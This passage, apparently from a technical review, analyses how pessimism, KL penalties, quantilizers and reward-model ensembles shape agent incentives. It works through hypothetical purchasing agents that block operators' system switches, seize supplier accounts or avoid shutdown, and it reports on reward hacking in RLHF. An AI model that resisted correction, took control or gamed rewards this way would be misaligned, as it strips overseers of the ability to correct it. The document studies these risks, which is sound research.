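The agent behaves as if its designers had stated this constraint, although they never do. The proof covers every reward function that agrees with the given one on the data and differs elsewhere, including some that give very low reward there. A pessimistic learner does nearly as well as possible under all of them at once, so it must rarely leave the data. The paper proves this property for eight methods, including MOPO and MOReL, assuming that the data cover everything the best policy would do.

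An agent that only imitates the data doesn't acquire this long-term incentive. In the paper's example grid, touching a key gives a reward of 1 and touching lava gives a reward of −1. Recorded runs end early if they touch the lava, while runs that reach the key stay there. An imitator chooses familiar actions one at a time and can still end up in the lava. An agent using Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration reaches the key, even if every recorded reward is zero, random or the negative of the true reward. It assigns short runs the lowest possible return because the data doesn't show what happens after them, so it prefers paths that continue.

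### Training on the wrong reward

The paper tested this effect by training about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. The tasks included 15 D4RL datasets and 15 tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. To make the rewards wrong, it replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. It then measured performance by the true reward.

The table gives scores for ATAC, a method that trains a policy against a pessimistic adversary. As before, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

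| Dataset | Recorded behavior | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
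| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first two Hopper datasets, agents with useless or reversed rewards did better than the agent with the true reward. An episode of Hopper or Walker2d ends when the robot falls, so longer recordings generally show better performance. An agent that tries to stay within the data learns to stay upright, which is most of the task.

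*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls this a positive data bias. Data have this bias if nearly every policy that stays within them and does well by the given reward also does well by the true reward. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how well the agent did. Agents trained on HalfCheetah data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents trained to imitate the data, and they did much worse on the mixture of half-trained and expert data. The Hopper data collected from many policies include many ways to stay upright, and the true reward made a large difference for agents trained on them.

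The effect also varied between algorithms. On the Walker2d data from a half-trained policy, the CQL algorithm scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 2.0 with zero reward. None of the five algorithms plans with a learned world model, so the experiments don't test MOPO or MOReL, which the proofs cover. The experimenters also used the true score to tune the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward. This gave the agents some information about the true reward, although the recorded rewards contained none.

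A company could use this incentive for safety by removing undesirable behavior from the data. The paper reports a test of this on 16 driving and navigation datasets, with every step that broke a safety rule deleted. ATAC then kept its violations within the benchmark's limit on 9 datasets, while the best specialized method for each dataset did so on 7. The purchasing company could delete all records of takeovers. Its agent would then avoid takeovers if it were pessimistic about everything outside the records, but an ensemble that generalizes well might still predict the outcome of a takeover confidently.

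The paper warns that data can also be biased against what the user wants, so that even the correct reward may not produce the right behavior. For example, replacing the rewards wouldn't easily correct for social prejudices in the data. The same problem could arise with records from a period when nobody altered, paused or replaced an automated system. A planner penalized for leaving those data would have an incentive to keep things that way, and repairing its objective might not remove that incentive.

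### Preventing a change

In another made-up case, the purchasing agent buys skillfully, for a reward of 8 and with u = 0.5. There is a 0.2 probability that the company's operators will switch to a new ordering system. The reward would still be 8 after the switch, but u would rise to 4 because the agent has no records from the new system. The agent can prevent the switch, for example by signing a contract that ties the company to the old system, but doing so lowers its reward by 1.

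If it allows the switch, its average u is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2. The penalized scores are therefore

allow: 8 − 1.2λ

prevent: 7 − 0.5λ.

Without a penalty, the agent allows the switch, because 8 is more than 7. With λ = 5, it prevents the switch, because 4.5 is more than 2. Its choice changes at λ = 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The planner in the earlier example needed a λ of about 1.95 to reject the glitch plan, and any λ that high would also make this agent prevent the switch.

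The agent gets the same reward with either system and loses 1 by interfering, so its objective alone would not lead it to interfere. It interferes because the quantity it maximizes also includes a penalty for its uncertainty, which it can reduce by controlling what the operators do.

Interfering may also have uncertain results. Let p be the probability of the change, u₀ and u₁ the model uncertainty before and after it, v the extra uncertainty that comes from preventing it, and C the cost of doing so. The agent prevents the change if

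λ[p(u₁ − u₀) − v] > C.

As with the permutation counts for shutdown, the result depends on the difference between two penalties. A stronger penalty gives the agent more reason to interfere if the bracket is positive and less reason if it is negative. The bracket is 0.7 if preventing the switch is routine. With λ = 5, the agent stops interfering once v exceeds 0.5.

| Planner | Score for allowing | Score for preventing | Choice |
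|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 7 | Allow |
| λ = 1 | 6.8 | 6.5 | Allow |
| λ = 5 | 2 | 4.5 | Prevent |
| λ = 5, with v = 1.5 | 2 | −3 | Allow |
| Zero reward in unknown situations | 6.4 | 7 | Prevent |

The last row uses a hard limit, as in MC-ETM, with a threshold that classifies only the new system as unknown. MOReL's negative reward would make allowing the switch look even worse.

A lasting change strengthens the incentive. Suppose the agent incurs the cost of 1 only once, but the new system would stay in place and the agent could not learn about it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra penalties add up to ten times the penalty for a single step, and the agent prevents the switch whenever λ exceeds about 0.14. An agent that could learn about the new system would expect u to fall over time and would have less reason to interfere.

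The other kinds of caution lead to different results. If human buyers would block such a switch once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 blocks it at most 1% of the time, however uncertain its world model is about the new system. Cohen and Hutter's agent won't block the switch in an unprecedented way if it gives enough weight to a model in which doing so ends all reward. But if buyers have often blocked such changes, only the new system is unprecedented, and the agent keeps a model in which the switch ends all reward, then allowing the switch has a worst-case value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, while blocking it is worth 7. The agent therefore blocks the switch unless it happens to defer to its mentor. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because blocking has precedents.

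Gaining control can also make the future more predictable. In the original example, takeover had the same u as skilled. But an agent that sets prices and delivery dates itself has less to predict, so u might fall to 0.1, as low as for routine orders. With λ = 5, takeover would then score 11.5, up from 9.5. A very strong penalty no longer helps, because takeover now scores 7 more than routine at every λ. MOPO's estimate of u makes this worse, because it includes randomness in outcomes as well as uncertainty from limited knowledge. Even if the model gave the exact probability that each supplier would raise its prices, the agent would still reduce its penalty by taking that decision away from them.

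### Agents that minimize surprise

Experiments on surprise-minimizing agents show how a preference for the familiar can lead to active control. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents that usually had no reward except

r(s) = log p(s),

where p is a running estimate of how likely each state is, given the states the agent has already visited in the current episode. Familiar states earn more. The agent also observes the current estimate, so it can plan how its actions will change what counts as familiar.

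In a static environment, an agent could do well at this by sitting still. Berseth and colleagues were interested in unstable environments, where things change whatever the agent does. In their example, a robot exposed to varied weather can build a shelter. Building it is unfamiliar at first, but conditions inside are much more predictable than outside.

The agents learned substantial skills without any reward for the task. In Tetris, where falling blocks pile up unless the player clears them, the agent played almost perfectly, matching one trained to avoid losing. In the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and keep their balance while objects hit them. Agents that sought novelty did badly in these environments, and the humanoid ones jumped off the cliff.

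Another experiment tested whether an agent would accept surprise now to avoid it later. Enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room, and the doors to the room moved between episodes. With a bonus for exploration during training, the agent learned to search for the doors, which increased its surprise at first but greatly reduced it afterward. Without the bonus, it didn't explore enough to find the room. So a penalty for unfamiliar states may not prevent an agent from taking unfamiliar steps that lead to lasting stability.

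Surprise differs from model uncertainty because a state can be rare in an episode even if the agent's model predicts it perfectly. These agents also learned by acting in their environments rather than from a fixed dataset, and they worked in games and simulations where the designers usually wanted them to gain control. The experiments therefore show that a preference for familiar states can motivate control, but not how strong that motive would be under a penalty like MOPO's.

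Surprise minimization is closer to an uncertainty penalty when it is combined with a task reward. Berseth and colleagues added the surprise term to task rewards, much as MOPO subtracts a penalty. Agents learned faster, and a humanoid robot fell less often while learning to walk. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did the same in a simulation of energy use. With a weight of 0.12 on the surprise term, energy use was more consistent than with a standard algorithm, and the agent settled on a policy that kept its environment more stable.

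Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimizing surprise might also help with badly specified rewards, by discouraging unusual behavior that the designer probably didn't intend. This could well work in a stable environment. But if the main source of surprise is a person who keeps changing things, minimizing surprise gives the agent a reason to stop that person.

### Evidence from episode lengths

None of these papers measures whether an uncertainty penalty makes an agent seek power or avoid shutdown. Cohen and Hutter report no experiments. The closest evidence is in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which records how long each robot stayed upright before its episode ended. The table gives the average number of steps for ATAC, out of a maximum of 1,000.

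| Dataset | Recorded behavior | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Walker2d, random policy | 20 | 228 | 231 | 150 | 215 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

The results for negated rewards are the most relevant to shutdown. Hopper's true reward includes 1 for every step the robot stays upright, so the negated reward subtracts 1 for each of those steps and gives the agent a reason to fall immediately. On data from a random policy, the robot trained with ATAC stayed up for 959 steps on average, while the recorded robots had fallen after 22. The robot trained with CQL fell after 6 steps on that data but stayed up for 962 on data from a half-trained policy. Pessimism can therefore make an agent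 keep operating even though its reward favors stopping.

Falling over is a poor substitute for being switched off, and the robots could control only their own bodies. The tuning also favored long episodes because it was guided by the true score, which rewards staying upright. Most importantly, when the experimenters trained agents with wrong rewards, they removed the final step of every fall from the data, so the data included no episode that ended in a fall. According to the paper, an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling, because the data would include the fallen state. The same reasoning suggests that including records of shutdowns in the data would weaken an agent's incentive to avoid being switched off.

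A direct test could build on the paper's suggestion to evaluate offline methods with wrong rewards. If the reward is zero everywhere, pessimism is the only reason for the agent to prefer one action to another. Experimenters could put this agent in a simulation where operators sometimes change the rules or switch the agent off, and where the agent can block them. They could vary λ and the number of recorded shutdowns. In the made-up ordering example, an agent with zero reward would lose no reward by interfering, so it would prevent the switch at any λ above zero.

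## When the reference policy or the uncertainty estimate is learned

The guarantees for quantilizers and KL penalties assume that the designer has the reference policy itself. In practice, designers usually have a record of what people did and a model trained on it to predict what they would do next. Planners also learn the error estimate u from the same data as the model whose errors it should cover. A planner that searches hard can exploit mistakes in either the learned reference policy or u.

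### Close to the imitator, far from the people

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to a learned imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Let ρ be the people's policy, ρ̂ the imitator and π the agent. Training makes KL(ρ‖ρ̂) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to everything people do. The penalty keeps KL(π‖ρ̂) small. Keeping both small does not limit KL(π‖ρ).

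Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. Then KL(ρ‖ρ̂) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

In the made-up purchasing example, the human buyers seized the supplier accounts once in 1,000 decisions. Suppose instead that they would never do so, and that the 0.001 reflects only the imitator's remaining uncertainty. With glitch excluded and β = 2, a KL penalty toward the real buyers would rule out takeovers, but the same penalty toward the imitator allows them 2.4% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that samples from the imitator chooses takeover 1% of the time.

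Over many decisions, the problem can get much worse. A Bayesian imitator is a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the people it imitates. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that buyers always seize the accounts once the ordering system has changed, and 0.999 to the hypothesis that they never do. If the agent seizes the accounts in 100 decisions in a row after a change, the imitator assigns the whole run a probability of 0.001, so the total penalty is 6.9 nats. If each seizure had an independent probability of 0.001, the penalty would be 691 nats. The mixture's penalty is so much smaller because the first seizure rules out the second hypothesis, after which the imitator predicts the other 99 with certainty and they add no penalty.

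### Why a new situation gives the agent an opening

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every policy a computer program can produce and gives shorter programs more weight. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The argument has five steps:

1. Take an event E that has never happened, and a policy π* that would earn nearly the maximum utility once it does.
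2. For each hypothesis about the people, write a second one that agrees with it until E happens and follows π* afterward.
3. The second program is longer by at most some number of bits Δ, which is enough to describe E, the utility function and how good π* has to be, plus a little fixed code. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Until E happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
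5. When E happens, the hypotheses that switch to π* hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π*.

The KL divergence of π* from the imitator is then at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the agent's remaining life. If Δ were 30, a budget of 21 nats would be enough for near-optimal behavior from E onward. An agent that finds the best policy within that budget would do at least as well as π*.

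The theorem about unprecedented events uses a similar copy that changes after E, but that copy makes a pessimistic agent hold back, while this one allows an optimizer to act.

More training data hardly helps. The amount of data affects the bound only because the simplest events gradually occur, and those that haven't yet occurred take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also wait for a chance to deviate from the imitator, because matching the imitator until then uses none of the budget.

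The theorem covers every utility function, including harmless ones. The danger depends on a further assumption that near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the only way to secure it permanently is to take control of the reward. Measuring distance by total variation instead would not solve the problem, because under a total variation budget only optimal actions become more likely, even if the reference is perfect.

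### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether real language models have this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B served as both the student and the reference policy. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

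The usual fixed penalty per token was tried first, but either a high-reward strategy overwhelmed it or it stopped the agent from learning at all. Agents were then trained with a network built to keep the KL divergence of a whole episode within a fixed budget, using budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty turns fit into 256 tokens. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish a pattern of silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent.

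GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the less optimized policy.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the divergence available per token. But silence stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token.

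Adopting a behavior that appears in one conversation out of 22,000 adds 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in Mixtral's training data answers a student with repeated silence, so they infer that the agent is further from the human teachers than from the model. This inference rests on plausibility, since nobody measured how often such transcripts occur, and text collected from the internet may include many broken ones.

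The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. One of the 10-nat agents earned much less reward than the others, and the experimenters discarded it as insufficiently optimized. The results therefore cover only agents that optimized successfully, and don't show how often training produces one.

Cohen and colleagues concede that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem, because both the model and the training were too weak. The experiment also leaves open whether near-optimal policies are generally simple, since silence is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its being optimal. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the result is still a warning because this imitator is an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner.

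*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients during training, in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The KL penalty raised the largest model's score from 26.3% to 52.8%, but the smallest model's only from 12.8% to 16.9%. Gradient regularization without a KL term did better than the KL penalty in most cases. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty whose reference was reset during training did slightly better than gradient regularization. These scores measure the quality of the final policies, so we can't tell from them whether the ordinary KL penalty did worse because its reference was learned.

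### Using the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to a more cautious imitator, which comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

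Here is a made-up example with two equally probable hypotheses about the company's buyers.

| Plan | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Skilled | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.115 | 0.10 |
| Takeover | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask the buyers | – | – | – | 0.04 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average and leaves takeover possible. The cautious one excludes it and asks for help 4% of the time.

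Write ρ_min for the cautious imitator. If the true policy ρ is among the hypotheses it kept, the proof that ρ_min constrains the agent at least as tightly takes two lines:

ρ_min(a) ≤ ρ(a) for every action a, and therefore

KL(π‖ρ_min) = E_π[log(π(a)/ρ_min(a))] ≥ E_π[log(π(a)/ρ(a))] = KL(π‖ρ).

Any policy within a given budget of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people it imitates. No finite budget allows an action those people would never take. The inequality ρ_min(a) ≤ ρ(a) also extends the quantilizer's guarantee to a learned reference, because a plan with probability at most ρ_min(a)/q also has probability at most ρ(a)/q.

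This is model conservatism applied to the reference policy. The agent is cautious about what people would do, which is a question of fact, and this caution limits the harm from a wrong objective. Unlike a penalty for uncertainty about a takeover's results, the caution doesn't disappear when the agent learns to predict those results well. But if buyers seize the accounts once in 1,000 decisions, the cautious imitator will learn to give takeover a probability close to 0.001. The agent then has only the protection that a known reference would give.

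### What the remedy costs

The agent has to be able to stop and ask. In the example, an agent that always chose for itself would have a divergence of at least log(1/0.96), or about 0.04 nats, per decision. If the hypotheses disagreed so much that every minimum was zero, no action would fit within any budget. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving zero utility to any run the agent leaves unfinished, so that it acts whenever its budget allows.

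Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the asking becomes rarer. If w is the starting probability of the true hypothesis and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

|A|·(24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator keeps the true hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. A 99% guarantee with w = 1/1,000 requires an α of 0.00001. With four actions, the limit is then about 10²⁰, which would allow the agent to ask in 10% of 10²³ decisions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound exists. As with the pessimistic agent and its mentor, letting the demonstrator make all the early choices would usually help.

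In their toy example, an imitator did far better than the bound. It learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the human agent. Clients would quit once they had strong evidence that the recommendations didn't follow their preferred mix. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation. But the true hypothesis was among the imitator's hypotheses from the start, and there were only 12 unknown quantities, each with three possible values.

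The list will probably not contain an exact match for a real demonstrator, and the proof doesn't cover approximate matches. Setting α also requires an estimate of w. Nobody yet knows how to compute anything like this imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their remedy. An ensemble of imitators might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every hypothesis that matters.

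A tight limit also reduces how far the agent can surpass people. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. Cohen and Hutter say the advantage of their pessimistic reward-maximizing agent over an imitation learner is that the imitation learner would aim only to match the demonstrator.

### Reward models trained to be pessimistic

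Caution can also go into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, report that a language model trained on a sufficiently pessimistic reward no longer needs a KL penalty. Their method, PET, begins with an ordinary reward model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. It then adjusts this model to minimize

(average score of its own favorite responses) − (average score of the reference policy's responses) + η·(error in predicting people's choices).

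PET uses best-of-64 sampling to find the responses that the model scores highest. The first two terms lower the scores of these responses, while the third, weighted by η, keeps the model consistent with the recorded choices, so a response keeps a high score only if the data support it.

The main test was summarizing Reddit posts with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's summary, and the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy in nats.

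| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to almost useless summaries, and the pessimistic one prevented this. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward made the summaries worse. In this test, a pessimistic reward could replace the penalty, but its best result was only 0.6 percentage points above what the ordinary reward achieved with the penalty. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the pessimistic policy's summaries to those of the KL-penalized policy 57.2% of the time.

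The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another random seed. PET's average over the two runs was 96.1, so the second run must have scored about 93.9, which is below DPO's score.

They prove that the best-of-n policy for the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, assuming the model can represent the true reward. The theorem doesn't cover the policies in the table, which were trained with reinforcement learning. Picking the best of 64 samples gives a policy at most log 64, or 4.2 nats, from the one that supplied the samples, and PET lowered the scores of responses that this search can find. The trained policy then moved 114 nats from the reference. It still wrote good summaries,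 which is encouraging, but a larger model or longer training might find overrated responses that PET never sampled.

This kind of pessimism covers errors caused by limited data. But if the people who compare responses consistently prefer a harmful one, PET must fit their choices.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Another way to be cautious about a learned reward is to train several reward models and lower the score wherever they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with groups of five models. In some groups, the models differed only in the random seed for their final training on human preferences. In others, they also differed in the seed for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.

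The reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but they disagreed about responses optimized to score well on one of them. In one summarization test, responses selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Selecting by the average score of five models raised this to 87.3% if the models shared their pretraining and to 90% if they didn't. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement made little difference, and using the lowest of the five scores was generally worse than the other rules.

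Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared errors. Policies trained to be helpful came to use lists in about half of their answers, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when policies were rewarded for quality, and became short and omitted numbers when policies were rewarded for factual accuracy. All five models favored these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

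These models had at most 3 billion parameters, but the problem has appeared in later work. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on other models' judgments of its solutions, without checking the answers. An ensemble of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but in both cases the reward kept rising late in training while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

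A different rule for combining the scores can't remove a shared error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules from one formula for the pessimistic reward,

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible values of r. A very large β gives the mean score and a very small one gives the minimum. Suppose that four models score a takeover at 12 and a fifth scores it at 2. The mean is 10, the minimum is 2, and the formula with β = 2 gives 5.2. If all five score it at 12, the result is 12 for every β.

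Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can never reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a response by 5, their scores are the same as if the response were better by 5 and the judges were right. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges, which is also the part that averaging reduces. Similarly, disagreement within the ensembles of world models behind many uncertainty penalties can't reveal an error that all the models share.

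Adding more judges therefore soon stops helping. If the errors of J judges have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ_e, their mean is as accurate as that of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ_e)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can gain from these errors. When an agent picks the best of K responses, the average overestimate, apart from any constant offset in the judges' scores, is at most √(2v·log K), where v measures the spread of the error in the judges' mean score. If each judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and K is 64, the bound is 2.9 for one judge, 2.2 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.0 for a hundred such judges. The bound assumes light-tailed errors, whereas a KL penalty can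 fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. If the search adapts to earlier scores, the bound also requires the judges to stay equally reliable on whatever the search tries next.

Detecting an error that all the judges share takes information from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks answers. If the outside measure is noisy, its noise looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Two closely related language models would probably not meet this condition.

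Another approach measures uncertainty by distance from familiar data instead of disagreement between reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) represents each response by a list of internal features and penalizes responses whose features are unusual for the model that training started from. The penalty follows from a worst-case argument. If the reward model's error is a weighted sum of the features, and its average square is at most B on ordinary responses, then the error on a response z standard deviations from the center is at most √B·z. The penalty grows with distance even if every reward model in an ensemble would agree. It both penalizes uncertainty and limits departure from a reference policy. However, it gives little protection against a shared error on responses whose features look ordinary.
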